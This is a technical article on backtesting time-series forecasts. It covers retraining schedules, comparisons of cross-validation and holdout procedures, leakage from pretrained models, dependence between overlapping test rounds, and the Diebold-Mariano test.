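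Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, forecast processor and memory use on eight servers at the bank ING two weeks ahead. They compared a model that was never refitted with one refitted every month. For the processor load of one server, the error of the never-refitted model rose sharply in the first weeks, then fell again without a refit, as the load changed and later returned to its old pattern. For the memory use of five servers, the error rose gradually, which could mean either that the model was ageing or that the series was becoming harder to forecast.

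### Series that change faster

Zanotti's results assume stable demand, and both retail data sets fit that assumption. How well the results apply to other series depends more on how much the relationship between a series' past and future changes than on how much the series itself moves. The M4 series move a lot, yet a linear regression that received new data every day but went a year without refitting was almost as accurate as one refit weekly.

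Refitting matters more when the relationship itself changes. In simulations, Katz found that refitting in every round worked best after an abrupt and lasting shift, but that rare refitting was better after an outlier or a short burst. A forecaster often can't tell from the latest few errors which of these has happened.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested refitting only when it seemed necessary, using data from ING's servers. An automatic detector triggered a refit when the recent pattern of a series differed from its earlier pattern. This reduced the number of refits by 50% to 67%, and for most of the 16 series the error stayed within about 5% of the error with monthly refits. But on the server with short, sudden changes, the error was 6% higher for processor load and 19% higher for memory use. The detector probably missed changes while it collected new reference data after each alarm.

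The retail studies also do not establish how the retraining schedule interacts with the length of the training window. Just after a jump, even a newly refitted model on an expanding window is trained mostly on old data, so frequent refitting may appear useless when the problem is the window. For a series with jumps, the backtest should also compare refitting schedules on sliding windows, over a period that contains at least one jump.

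## Sixty-two real series: whether a backtest predicts later error

A backtest estimates how large a method's errors will be on future data. Cerqueira and colleagues checked how accurate such estimates are. They hid the last part of each of many series, ran 11 testing procedures on the rest, and compared each procedure's error estimate with the model's actual error on the hidden part. Some procedures were backtests and the others were forms of cross-validation.

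### Testing the tests

The 62 real series contain between 949 and 3,000 half-hourly, hourly or daily observations. They include water consumption in Porto, air quality in an Italian city, share prices, river flows and births in Quebec. For each series, the researchers

1. set aside the last 30% of the observations;
2. used each procedure on the first 70% to estimate the model's RMSE;
3. fitted the model to the whole of the first 70%, forecast the last 30% one step ahead, and computed the RMSE, which is the "later error";
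4. subtracted the later error from each estimate.

The researchers ranked the 11 procedures on each series by the absolute difference between the estimated RMSE and the later RMSE, then averaged each procedure's ranks over the series. If the later RMSE is 10, estimates of 12 and 8 are both off by 2.

The model was Cubist, a set of if-then rules with a linear regression attached to each. It forecast the next value from the previous 6 to 30 values, depending on the series. Two other kinds of model led to similar conclusions.

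In this table, the percentages and blocks refer to the first 70% of the series:

| Procedure | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | first 70% | last 30% |
| Repeated holdout | the 60% before a random origin | the next 10%, for ten origins |
| Expanding blocks | all earlier blocks | blocks 2 to 10 in turn |
| Sliding blocks | the most recent block | blocks 2 to 10 in turn |
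| Expanding blocks with a gap | all earlier blocks except the latest | the remaining blocks in turn |
| Expanding, one at a time | all earlier observations | the next observation |
| Sliding, one at a time | a fixed number of recent observations | the next observation |
| Shuffled cross-validation | a random 90% | the other 10%, ten times |
| Shuffled, with removal | the same, without observations close in time to the test data | the other 10%, ten times |
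| Blocked cross-validation | nine of ten unshuffled blocks | the other block, ten times |
| Blocked, with gaps | the same, without the observations next to the test block | the other block, ten times |

Repeated holdout is a backtest with random origins instead of a fixed step. A fixed step can coincide with a cycle in the data. With daily data and a step of seven days, every test window begins on the same day of the week. Random origins avoid this, but their test windows often overlap. In a series of 3,000 observations, the backtest uses the first 2,100 (70%). Each round trains on 1,260 observations and tests on 210, so the origin can lie between observations 1,260 and 1,890. The ten test windows contain 2,100 forecasts, but they all fall within the same 840 observations, 1,261 to 2,100.

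### Stationary and non-stationary series

The researchers first simulated three stationary processes, with 1,000 series of 200 values each. In the first, each value depends on the previous three. In the second, it depends on the latest random shock and the one before. The third imitates the seasonal pattern of accidental deaths in the United States.

Cross-validation generally did better than a single holdout on all three processes, as earlier work had found. Expanding blocks with a gap ranked best on the first process. Cross-validation did best on the second, where the block methods ranked worst. The procedures were hard to tell apart on the third.

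On the 62 real series, repeated holdout had the best average rank, with single holdout close behind. Blocked cross-validation was the best form of cross-validation. Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues had already found in their 2017 paper, *A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, that backtests gave the most accurate estimates on 53 real series.

A statistical test classified 31 of the 62 series as stationary and 31 as non-stationary. Shuffled cross-validation ranked first on the stationary series, followed by repeated holdout. On the non-stationary series, the two holdout methods were the best and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst.

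Each group contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Nine of the 31 stationary series are share prices of aerospace companies over the same four years, and five are energy loads of one hospital. Ten of the 31 non-stationary series come from the air-quality data of one Italian city. The share prices could count as stationary because the researchers removed trends before the test by taking the differences between consecutive values.

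In 2020, Cerqueira and colleagues published a revised version with 174 series, of which 97 were stationary and 77 were not. Of these, 149 came from a public library of time series. Some of the findings changed:

| | 62 series (2019) | 174 series (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Best on stationary series | shuffled cross-validation | blocked cross-validation |
| Best on non-stationary series | repeated and single holdout | repeated holdout |
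| Shuffled cross-validation on stationary series | best | among the worst |
| Shuffled cross-validation on non-stationary series | among the worst | worst |
| Most often the closest estimate | repeated holdout | blocked cross-validation |

The results for non-stationary series are more reliable, since both versions favour repeated holdout and advise against shuffling. For stationary series, the best procedure depended on the collection. Even within the larger collection, each procedure's rank varied widely from series to series.

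The later error comes from a single test window, so a procedure can estimate a model's usual error well and still miss the later error because the last 30% of the series was unusually easy or hard. Averaging over many series reduces this problem but does not remove it. The design may also favour single holdout, because the researchers measured the later error in the same way, by training once and testing on one long stretch.

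### Why some estimates are too low and others too high

In the 2019 results, cross-validation tended to understate the later error and the time-ordered procedures tended to overstate it. In the 2020 results, most procedures overstated the error, including blocked cross-validation. The exceptions were the two shuffled forms of cross-validation and the two procedures that move forward one observation at a time.

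If more data improve the model, the average error across rounds should overstate the final model's error, because the rounds train on less data. With 2,100 observations in ten blocks, the expanding procedure trains on 210 observations in its first round and 1,890 in its last, an average of 1,050. The final model trains on all 2,100.

The one-at-a-time procedures probably understate the later error because they refit the model at every observation, while the model that produced that error stayed unchanged through the last 30% of the series. The same mismatch arises when a company refits its model less often than its backtest does.

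In shuffled cross-validation, the training data surround the test observations in time, so the model is tested under conditions it was already trained on.

### The case for cross-validation

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argued in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that ordinary cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series only from its own past values, as long as the model's errors are uncorrelated.

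A series can be arranged as a table in which each row contains a target and the values just before it. For a model that uses two past values, the row for month 30 has months 28 and 29 as inputs and month 30 as the target. Shuffling the rows does not let the model fill in month 30 from month 31, because the inputs always come before the target. The row for month 31 may be in the training data, but it only helps to estimate the general relationship between past and future values. If the model includes every past value that matters, the part of month 30 it cannot predict is noise, and neighbouring rows contain no information about that noise.

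The argument fails if the model leaves out something important. Suppose a shop's sales depend on the previous month's sales and on a slow trend that the model ignores. The errors for months 29 and 31 will then resemble the error for month 30. A flexible model can pick up this pattern from the neighbouring rows and look more accurate than it would be on future months.

Forecasters can check for this with a function in *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman. It cross-validates an autoregressive model and runs the Ljung-Box test, which looks for correlation between each error and earlier ones, by default up to 24 steps back. If the test finds correlation, the cross-validated error may be too low.

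Cross-validation is attractive in practice because it uses scarce data better. With 200 observations, a 70/30 holdout trains on 140 and tests on 60. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 180 in each fold and tests on all 200 across the ten folds. If the squared errors were independent, the holdout's average would be about √(200/60), or 1.8, times as noisy. Bergmeir and colleagues also used series of 200 values in their simulations, and cross-validation gave consistently more accurate estimates when the model was correctly specified.

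Cerqueira and colleagues objected that this comparison was unfair to time-ordered testing, which used only one test set while cross-validation averaged over several, and that the evidence came from stationary and mostly artificial series. In their 2020 version, they tested the argument about scarce data directly on 90 real series, starting with only 100 observations for estimating the error and adding 100 at a time. The procedures ranked in roughly the same order throughout, so cross-validation had no special advantage when data were short.

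### A small bias that remains

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, showed that uncorrelated errors are not enough to make cross-validation unbiased. Write the observed value as y = μ + ε, where μ is the best possible forecast and ε is the unpredictable part. Let m be the forecast of a model fitted without that observation. The squared test error is

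(y − m)² = ε² + (μ − m)² + 2με − 2mε

The ε² term is the same for all models, and (μ − m)² measures how far the model's forecast is from the best possible one. For cross-validation to rank models correctly on average, the other two terms should average zero. The term 2με averages zero because μ is determined before ε occurs.

The term 2mε is the problem. Suppose the model forecasts each month as a fixed multiple of the month before. Month 30 is the target in one row and the input in the next. Leaving out the first row still leaves month 30 in the second, so the surprise in month 30 influences the fitted multiple. The forecast m therefore depends slightly on the ε it is tested against. This cannot happen when all the training data come before the test observation.

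The bias can differ between models, so it could affect which one a forecaster chooses. It disappears as the series grows, but Lusompa does not estimate its size in short series. Cross-validation did well in the simulations with only 200 values, which suggests that the bias is often small. Lusompa recommends blocked forms of cross-validation to forecasters concerned about it.

### Eight schemes under slow drift

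Real series differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say why one procedure beats another. Schnaubelt therefore simulated series whose behaviour changed in known ways. Each series had 10,000 values, and each value depended on up to five previous ones. In different experiments, the mean, the variance or the coefficients on previous values changed over time.

Schnaubelt simulated 1,000 series for each kind of change, held back the last 20% of each series, and used eight schemes to estimate the error from the first 80%. Cross-validation and the multi-round time-ordered schemes each used ten rounds. The error measure was the share of variance the model did not explain.

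The table gives the typical miss for a linear regression, in percentage points. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the later error:

| What changed | Last 10% | Last 30% | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Sliding window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Mean jumped | 10.4 | 12.8 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
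| Coefficients shrank steadily | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Coefficients rose and fell in cycles | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Coefficients jumped | 8.5 | 9.9 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The first two columns are single holdouts. The table omits two schemes. One is an expanding window scored on all later data, which was the best scheme when the coefficients shrank steadily (2.9). The other is blocked cross-validation with gaps, which gave almost the same results as blocked cross-validation without gaps.

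Cross-validation was the most accurate method when nothing changed, but it beat an expanding window by only 0.1 points. When the coefficients jumped, shuffled cross-validation was 2.2 points worse than an expanding window and 4.9 points worse than a holdout of the last 10%. A forecaster who does not know whether a series is changing therefore risks little by testing in time order. Cross-validation kept its advantage when the coefficients moved in cycles, because old conditions returned and old data remained useful.

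### Why drift misleads cross-validation

Schnaubelt explains these results with an approximation for the simplest case, in which each value depends only on the one before it. Let a be the coefficient when the model was trained, b the coefficient when it is tested, and n the number of training observations. Leaving out a correction for changes within the training window, the share of the variance that the model explains is about

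b² − (b − a)² − (1 − a²)/n

The first term is the best possible score, the second is the error added by drift, and the third is the error added by estimating the coefficient from limited data. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.6, drift adds 0.01. With 1,000 training observations, estimation adds about 0.0005, so drift adds about twenty times as much. With 50 observations, the two add about the same amount. More training data therefore helps in short series, but in long ones it matters more that the test involves as much drift as the real forecast will.

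Suppose the coefficient drifts at a constant rate. In Schnaubelt's layout, the final model trains on the first 80% of the series, so its estimated coefficient is roughly the true value at the 40% point. It then forecasts the last 20%, which is on average half the series length after that point. Shuffled cross-validation draws its test observations from the same 80% as its training data, so they are much closer in time. By the formula, drift adds only about a fifth as much error in shuffled cross-validation as in the forecasts of the last 20%. With the expanding window it adds a little over a third as much, because the early rounds cover shorter stretches of time.

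When the coefficients shrank steadily, the series also became harder to forecast, and all eight schemes were too optimistic. Shuffled cross-validation understated the unexplained share by 3.2 points on average, the expanding window by 1.8 and a holdout of the last 10% by 0.8. Testing in time order therefore reduces the understatement without removing it. Time-ordered tests tend to overstate the error, but forecasters cannot rely on this as a safety margin.

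Estimates for individual series can be far off even when the average bias is small. When the coefficients jumped, the expanding window's average bias was only 0.4 points, but its typical miss was 11.2 points. Its estimate was too high for some series and too low for others, depending on whether the jumps made the later data easier or harder to forecast.

Schnaubelt also tested the schemes on shares in the S&P 500 index from 1990 to 2015, predicting which would do better than the median share on a given day. Shuffled cross-validation again gave the worst estimates, and time-ordered schemes gave the closest. The difference between them was around 10% of the estimated error.

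### Leakage and the length of the gap

Leakage occurs when information from the test window reaches the model before testing. Placing the training window before the test window prevents most of it, but targets that span several time steps also require a gap between the two windows, as in the earlier example of ten-day share-price fluctuations.

*Information Flow and Market Risk*, the stock volatility study, forecasts average volatility over the next 1, 5 or 22 trading days. It creates the gap by dropping the last h possible forecast origins before each validation or test block, where h is the horizon.

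If the test block begins with a forecast made on day 1,001 and the horizon is 22 days, the study drops days 979 to 1,000. The last remaining training example is from day 978, and its target ends on day 1,000. The study drops these days before both rescaling the inputs and fitting the model, because an average computed with them would also carry information forward.

The gap ensures that the training data were available when each forecast was made, but it does not make them independent of the test data. The study measures each day's volatility from the previous 252 trading days, so at a horizon of one day, the target and the latest volatility value the model can use have 250 days in common. Using those days is legitimate because the forecaster would have known them. The overlap makes the target very persistent, which helps to explain why repeating the last known value had the lowest average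 loss at every horizon. It also makes successive forecast errors strongly correlated.

Longer gaps remove the most recent and often most useful training data. In the 2020 study by Cerqueira and colleagues, expanding blocks did worse on the real series with a gap of one block than without a gap. Schnaubelt's gaps of five observations made almost no difference. Both studies used one-step-ahead forecasts, so no training target extended into the test window. A gap as long as the horizon is enough to keep training targets out of the test window, and a longer one needs a separate justification.

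### Models that may already know the test period

A gap cannot help if the model has already been trained on information from the test period. This can happen with a pretrained model, which its developers trained on a large collection of data before the forecaster obtained it.

The volatility study uses such a model to prepare one of its inputs. ModernFinBERT is a language model that classifies financial texts as bullish, bearish or neutral. The researchers applied it to *New York Times* articles published between 2000 and 2022 and used the results to forecast volatility over the same period. Its developers do not disclose when its training data end, and the earliest date that the researchers could verify for this version is 4 July 2025. The model may therefore have learned from texts written after the events described in the articles, or even from some of the articles themselves.

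Suppose an article from early 2008 reports that a bank has raised new capital. A reader at the time might have considered this good news, but a model trained on later accounts of the financial crisis might associate the bank's name with collapse and classify the article as bearish. The forecast would then benefit from hindsight, even though every article was dated before the forecast origin.

The researchers therefore describe their results as measured with hindsight, which does not show how the system would have performed at the time. Hindsight gave little visible advantage, since adding the news measures improved the basic volatility model in only two of 33 combinations of share and horizon, and neither improvement survived a stricter test. If the news measures had helped, the researchers could not have told whether the cause was real predictive value or contamination.

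The same reasoning applies to a forecasting model pretrained on many time series. If its training data included the series under test, the model may have partly memorized the values it is supposed to forecast. Even if that series was not included, the training data may have contained related series from the same months. A model trained on data showing how electricity demand fell in one country during a lockdown has an unfair advantage in forecasting the fall in a neighbouring country. Every round on old data would share this advantage, so the errors could be small and vary little between rounds, which could be mistaken for robustness.

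The safest remedy is to test only on data from after the model's release, since the release date is usually easier to establish than the end of the training data. This leaves few rounds. For example, a model released in July 2025 and monthly data up to November 2026 would give 16 months to test on, enough for two rounds with non-overlapping six-month test windows.

The older rounds can still help detect contamination. The forecaster can score the pretrained model and a simple benchmark fitted only to past data on the same windows, before and after the release date. If the pretrained model's errors are 20% smaller than the benchmark's before the release and only 5% smaller afterwards, contamination could explain the change, but so could a shift in the series that affects the two methods differently. Two clean rounds are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

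## Temperature and COVID-19 studies: rounds that overlap

Overlapping test windows give a forecaster more rounds, but, as the 60-month example showed, the extra rounds add much less information than independent rounds would. Two studies from 2026 use overlapping rounds, one moving its test window by half the window's length each time and the other by a single day. Both warn readers not to treat the rounds as independent.

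### Four test windows in 25 years of weather

In *An Interpretable Low-Rank State-Space Model for Multi-Horizon Simulation*, Kotharkar and Stein (2026) simulate daily temperatures over five regions of the United States. They reduce each day's temperature map to four numbers, each measuring how strongly one typical pattern is present. The most important pattern shows whether the whole region is warm or cold. Their models describe how the four numbers change from day to day and generate 100 possible futures up to 120 days ahead.

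The data run from 1940 to 2025. The training window expands, the test windows last ten years and the step is five years:

| Round | Training window | Test window | Years shared with the next test window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1940–2000 | 2001–2010 | 2006–2010 |
| 2 | 1940–2005 | 2006–2015 | 2011–2015 |
| 3 | 1940–2010 | 2011–2020 | 2016–2020 |
| 4 | 1940–2015 | 2016–2025 | none |

The models stay fixed through each test window, and a new set of simulations starts about every 90 days.

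One measure is coverage, the share of actual temperatures that fall inside the range a model expects to contain 90% of them. Kotharkar and Stein report its mean and standard deviation over the four rounds. A benchmark that replays past weather from the same time of year had a coverage of 0.843 ± 0.029 around the Gulf of Mexico, the largest spread they show. One of their own models had a coverage of 0.916 ± 0.004 in the Upper Midwest. Because the test windows overlap, they call this variation a "robustness summary" rather than variation between independent samples.

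They also compared each model with a hybrid that gradually switches to replayed weather at longer horizons. For one model, the hybrid lowered the average error at 90 to 120 days by 1.49, from about 53.0 to 51.5. The error score measures the distance between simulated and actual temperature maps. They estimated an interval of 1.05 to 1.92 for this gain by repeatedly drawing random samples of the simulation start dates within each region and round. They call the interval descriptive, again because of the overlap.

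### A new round every day

Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, asked whether data on Google searches and the pandemic help to forecast each other. They fitted one LightGBM model to the past 14 days of the series being forecast and another to the past 14 days of both series. Both models forecast 1 to 14 days ahead.

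Each round uses a 400-day stretch of data. After allowing for the 14 days of history and the longest horizon, 373 days remain on which a forecast can start. The first 223 are used for training and the last 150 for testing. The stretch then moves forward by one day, which gives between 435 and 1,270 rounds per pair of series. There is no gap between training and test data, so at the 14-day horizon the last 13 training targets fall after the day of the first test forecast, although this affects both models alike.

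The table shows how much the search data changed the RMSE on average, and how often they reduced it:

| Search term and forecast series | Rounds | Average change in RMSE | Rounds in which searches helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "loss of smell", US cases | 828 | 9.9% lower | 64% |
| "lockdown", strictness of US policy | 693 | 0.9% lower | 73% |
| "loss of smell", world cases | 1,270 | 1.5% lower | 31% |
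| "covid symptoms", US hospital patients | 982 | 1.8% higher | 57% |
| "covid test", share of US tests positive | 435 | 7.0% higher | 18% |

The two measures disagree in the third and fourth rows because a minority of rounds with large changes determined the average. For US cases, the gain from "loss of smell" grew from about 1% one day ahead to about 18% fourteen days ahead.

Velichko and Mahmoud note that neighbouring rounds share 399 of their 400 days. They read the last column as a measure of how persistent an effect was over time, not as a count of successful replications. They also plot the range of the middle half of the rounds around each average and say that it is not a confidence interval.

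The test forecasts in the 828 rounds for "loss of smell" and US cases start on only 977 different days, enough for six complete test windows of 150 days. If searches were equally likely to help or hurt, the share of successes in six independent rounds would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so 64% is well within the range of chance. An analyst who ignored the warning and treated all 828 rounds as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.5/√828, or 1.7 points. The 64% would then be eight standard errors above 50% and would look like overwhelming evidence that searches help.

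### Why rounds resemble each other

Errors from different rounds can be correlated because the rounds share test data or training data, or because similar conditions persist from one round to the next.

Shared test data are the most obvious source of dependence between rounds. If 2008 was hard to forecast, it raised the errors of both temperature rounds whose test windows include it. Placing the test windows end to end removes this source of dependence, but not the other two.

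Shared training data give the models in different rounds similar coefficients and therefore similar faults. The fourth temperature round trains on all 61 years of data used in the first. Sliding windows reduce this overlap but seldom remove it. With a 36-month training window and six-month test windows set end to end, neighbouring rounds still share 30 months of training data. Each round's test window also becomes training data for the next round, so an unusual half-year can raise one model's error and distort the next model's coefficients.

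The effect of persistent conditions depends on how long they last compared with the test window. In the temperature data, the region-wide pattern has a day-to-day correlation between 0.68 and 0.80 after removing the seasonal cycle. If the correlation is 0.75 after one day and shrinks by that factor each further day, it falls below 0.02 after two weeks, so this persistence hardly matters for a ten-year test window. An epidemic wave can last for months and so affect two neighbouring test windows of 150 days.

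Some conditions, such as a warming climate, persist through the whole backtest. The benchmark that replays old weather does not account for warming, and its coverage was 2.9 percentage points too low on average. Kotharkar and Stein think long-term climate change is a likely reason. An error that occurs in every round adds nothing to the spread, so the standard deviation across rounds can be small despite it.

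### The variance of an average of dependent rounds

Let c(0) be the variance of a round error, and let c(j) be the covariance between the errors of two rounds that are j rounds apart. Suppose that these values are the same throughout the backtest. The variance of the mean of K round errors is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of rounds, divided by K². K of these pairs match a round with itself and contribute c(0) each. There are 2(K − j) pairs at distance j. With four rounds, for example, the 16 pairs consist of 4 at distance zero, 6 at distance one, 4 at distance two and 2 at distance three. The total is therefore

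Var(mean) = (1/K²) [K c(0) + 2 Σ (K − j) c(j)]

or, after dividing through by K,

Var(mean) = (1/K) [c(0) + 2 Σ (1 − j/K) c(j)]

where j runs from 1 to K − 1. If the rounds are independent, every c(j) is zero and the variance is c(0)/K, as the naive interval assumes. Positive covariances make it larger.

The effective number of rounds is the number of independent rounds whose mean would have the same variance. Writing r(j) for the correlation c(j)/c(0), it is

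K_eff = K / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/K) r(j)]

In the temperature study, neighbouring test windows share five of their ten years, and windows further apart share none. If errors in different years are independent and equally variable, and the error for a given year is the same in both rounds that include it, then r(1) is 0.5. The effective number of rounds is 4 / (1 + 2 × 0.75 × 0.5) = 4/1.75, or about 2.3. This is slightly below the 2.5 ten-year windows that the 25 distinct years would make, because the mean over rounds counts the years 2006 to 2020 twice and the others once.

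Rounds that do not overlap can still be dependent. If neighbouring rounds have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further round of distance, then for ten rounds the sum Σ (1 − j/10) × 0.5^j is about 0.80. The ten rounds are then equivalent to 10/(1 + 2 × 0.80) = 10/2.6, or about 3.8 independent rounds.

Dependence also makes the spread itself too small, because correlated errors lie close to their own mean. The expected value of the usual sample variance is

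K/(K − 1) × [c(0) − Var(mean)]

For the four temperature rounds this is only 75% of c(0). The usual (naive) standard error computed from them is therefore too small for two reasons, and the right value is about 1.5 times as large. With the ten rounds, it is about 1.8 times as large. Around the Gulf of Mexico, the benchmark's coverage is 0.057 below its target of 0.90, which is 3.9 naive standard errors but only about 2.6 after the correction.

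The intervals for the hybrid models have the same fault, because Kotharkar and Stein sampled each round separately, as if a year that appears in two rounds were two different years. Under the same assumptions, the interval for the gain of 1.49 should be about 1.3 times as wide, from roughly 0.9 to 2.1. They also treated the five regions as independent, although some overlap on the map. If the gain were identical in all five regions, the interval would be about three times as wide as the original but would still just exclude zero, so the overlap weakens the evidence for the hybrid without overturning it.

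Shared faults can limit the effective number of rounds however long the backtest is. If every pair of rounds has the same correlation r, the formula reduces to K / [1 + (K − 1)r]. With r = 0.2, ten rounds are equivalent to 3.6 independent rounds and a hundred to 4.8, and the effective number never exceeds five.

### What a smaller step adds

In the 60-month example, with its six-month test windows, the test data are the 24 months from 37 to 60 whatever the step. Suppose again that monthly errors are independent and that the error for a given month is the same whichever round forecasts it:

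| Step | Rounds | Forecasts | Effective number of rounds | Factor by which the naive standard error is too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 24 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 7 | 42 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 months | 10 | 60 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 19 | 114 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The effective number falls slightly as the step shrinks, because the months in the middle of the test period count more often than those at the ends. The naive interval also becomes narrower and more misleading.

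A smaller step does add some information, because forecasts of the same month from different origins are not identical. The extra information matters most for the error at a single horizon. With a step of six months, the example has only four forecasts six months ahead. If the data begin in January, all four are for June or December, so their errors could be a poor guide to the rest of the year. With a step of one month, there are 19 such forecasts, covering every calendar month.

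A small step also makes the result depend less on when testing starts. Shifting every origin by a few weeks can move an outlier from one test window to another and noticeably change the average, and averaging over many nearby origins reduces this variation. A small step is useful for plotting errors over time too, and Velichko and Mahmoud use theirs mainly to find periods in which an effect persisted.

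Moving the window one day at a time takes more computing. They fit two models for each of 14 horizons in both directions, or 56 fits per round and nearly 380,000 in total. A step of 30 days would have needed about a thirtieth as many.

A sensible default is to place the test windows end to end when calculating the standard error and to use a smaller step when estimating the error at each horizon. In the temperature study, five test windows of five years each would have covered the 25 years exactly once.

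### The Diebold-Mariano test

The Diebold-Mariano test, introduced in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995), checks whether the average paired difference between two methods' errors is larger than chance would explain. It works with any measure of error, including asymmetric ones, and allows the errors to be correlated over time.

Let D be the first method's loss minus the second's on one forecast, for example the difference between their squared errors. If there are N forecasts at horizon h, the test statistic is

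DM = (mean of D) / √V, where V = (1/N) [C(0) + 2 Σ C(j)]

C(j) is the estimated covariance between values of D that are j periods apart, and here the sum runs from j = 1 to h − 1. This is the variance formula for dependent rounds, applied to single forecasts. The factor (1 − j/N) is missing only because the usual estimate of C(j), which adds up N − j products and divides by N, already includes it.

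The sum stops at h − 1 because good forecasts made h or more periods apart have no surprises in common. A three-month forecast made in January misses any surprises in February, March and April. One made in February shares the surprises of March and April, and one made in April shares none. The rule can fail when the size of the errors persists, as it does in financial markets, where turbulence can last for months, and V then needs more covariances.

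In large samples the statistic follows the standard normal distribution if the methods are equally accurate, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In small samples the test finds differences too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying the statistic by

√[(N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N) / N]

and comparing the result with Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal. For 100 forecasts six steps ahead, the factor is 0.94. For 16 forecasts it is 0.66 and the 5% threshold is 2.13, so the original statistic has to exceed about 3.3.

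With h = 1, the corrected statistic is the ordinary t statistic for paired differences. Over the five M5 windows, the statistic for the recursive against the non-recursive model at the product-store level is −4.1, and its absolute value exceeds the threshold of 2.78 for five observations. For the middle-out against the non-recursive model over all levels, it is −1.3, which is not significant. Both results assume that the five windows are independent.

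### When the estimated variance is negative

With few forecasts at a long horizon, the formula for V can give a negative number, and then the test statistic is undefined. For example, if D takes the values 3, 1, 3 and 1, the deviations from the mean are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so C(0) = 1 and C(1) = −0.75. At a horizon of two, the bracket is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

This happens because the test measures each deviation from the sample's own mean, so the deviations add up to zero. If the sum included all N − 1 covariances, the bracket would therefore always be zero. When h is close to N, the test uses nearly all of them, so the estimate is close to zero and can be positive or negative.

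Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often V is negative. In simulations with a horizon of six, V was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% with eight. The 60-month example with a step of one month has 19 forecasts six months ahead, so it is close to the 16-forecast case. They also imitated a published study of euro-area inflation that forecast up to three years ahead. About 15% of the estimates were negative with 25 forecasts eight quarters ahead, and about a third were negative with 21 forecasts twelve quarters ahead.

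Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the difference significant. This does little harm if negative estimates are rare, as they are for forecasts one or two steps ahead. But in the worst simulated cases, a test meant to have a 10% false-positive rate had a rate of almost 50%. Treating negative estimates as no evidence of a difference was safer, with a false-positive rate of up to about 16%, but the test then often missed real differences.

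Another remedy gives distant covariances less weight, which prevents a negative total. Rossi and Inoue present such a variance estimate for tests across window lengths. But in the small samples that Harvey and colleagues simulated, a test with such weights also gave false findings almost 50% of the time in the worst cases. Shrinking the covariances understates the dependence when the true covariances are positive, and the t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom does not account for errors in estimating V.

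For horizons longer than one step, they prefer a method that Coroneo and Iacone proposed in 2016. It splits the differences into slow and fast waves and estimates V from the average strength of the few slowest, so the estimate cannot be negative. It also uses much stricter thresholds. With 16 forecasts, it uses two waves and a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a 5% threshold of 2.78. The rate of false findings stayed below 12% in nearly all the simulations, against an intended 10%. The exceptions were samples of eight forecasts at long horizons with strongly correlated errors, where using a single wave worked better. For one-step forecasts, the corrected Diebold-Mariano test was about as reliable and better at detecting real differences.

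Applying the test to round averages leaves even fewer observations. An correlation estimated from four rounds has a standard error of roughly 0.5, as large as the true correlation between neighbouring temperature rounds. The estimates are also biased downwards because deviations from the mean add up to zero. This makes the estimated correlations at all distances sum to −0.5, even when the rounds are strongly and positively related. With a handful of rounds, it is therefore better to calculate the correlation from the design, as in the temperature example, or to run the test on the individual forecasts at one horizon.

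More forecasts help less when the differences are strongly dependent. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) shows that the Diebold-Mariano test becomes less able to detect a real difference as the dependence grows. This happens because dependence lowers the effective number of forecasts. Suppose one method is better by 0.4 standard deviations of D. With 100 independent forecasts, the statistic would be about √100 × 0.4 = 4. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each further step, the 100 forecasts are worth about 12 independent ones. The statistic would then be only about 1.4, even with the correct variance.

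## Simulated series and electricity prices: what an interval over rounds covers

Allowing for dependence between rounds gives a more accurate picture of the uncertainty in a backtest's estimate of a method's average error. But a forecaster about to use the method often wants to know the error in the next test window, which varies much more than the average. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Intervals for Prediction Errors in Time Series Forecasting*, studied both and found that the naive interval was somewhat too narrow for the average error and far too narrow for the next window's error.

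### The average error and the next one

The expected test error is a method's average error over all possible histories and test windows. It is a fixed number that nobody can observe. The next-window error is the method's error on the coming test window, and we can calculate it once that window has passed. Xu and colleagues call it the "stochastic test error" because it depends on what happens in that window.

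A researcher comparing two methods, or a company choosing one for many years of use, needs the expected test error. An energy company that holds reserves against errors in its demand forecasts for the next few days needs the next-window error. So do a shop that sets safety stocks and an analyst who wants an alarm when errors become unusually large.

With independent data and thousands of test cases, the two quantities are almost equal because chance differences between cases average out. Forecasters usually have short test windows with correlated errors, so the next-window error can be far from its expected value. A confidence interval is for a fixed unknown quantity, and a prediction interval is for a future outcome.

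### A simulation with a known answer

Xu and colleagues generated series of 1,000 time steps. Each step had 20 predictors, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The outcome was the sum of the first four predictors plus noise, and the other 16 had no effect. The noise at each step was half the previous noise plus a fresh shock, which gave it an autocorrelation of 0.5.

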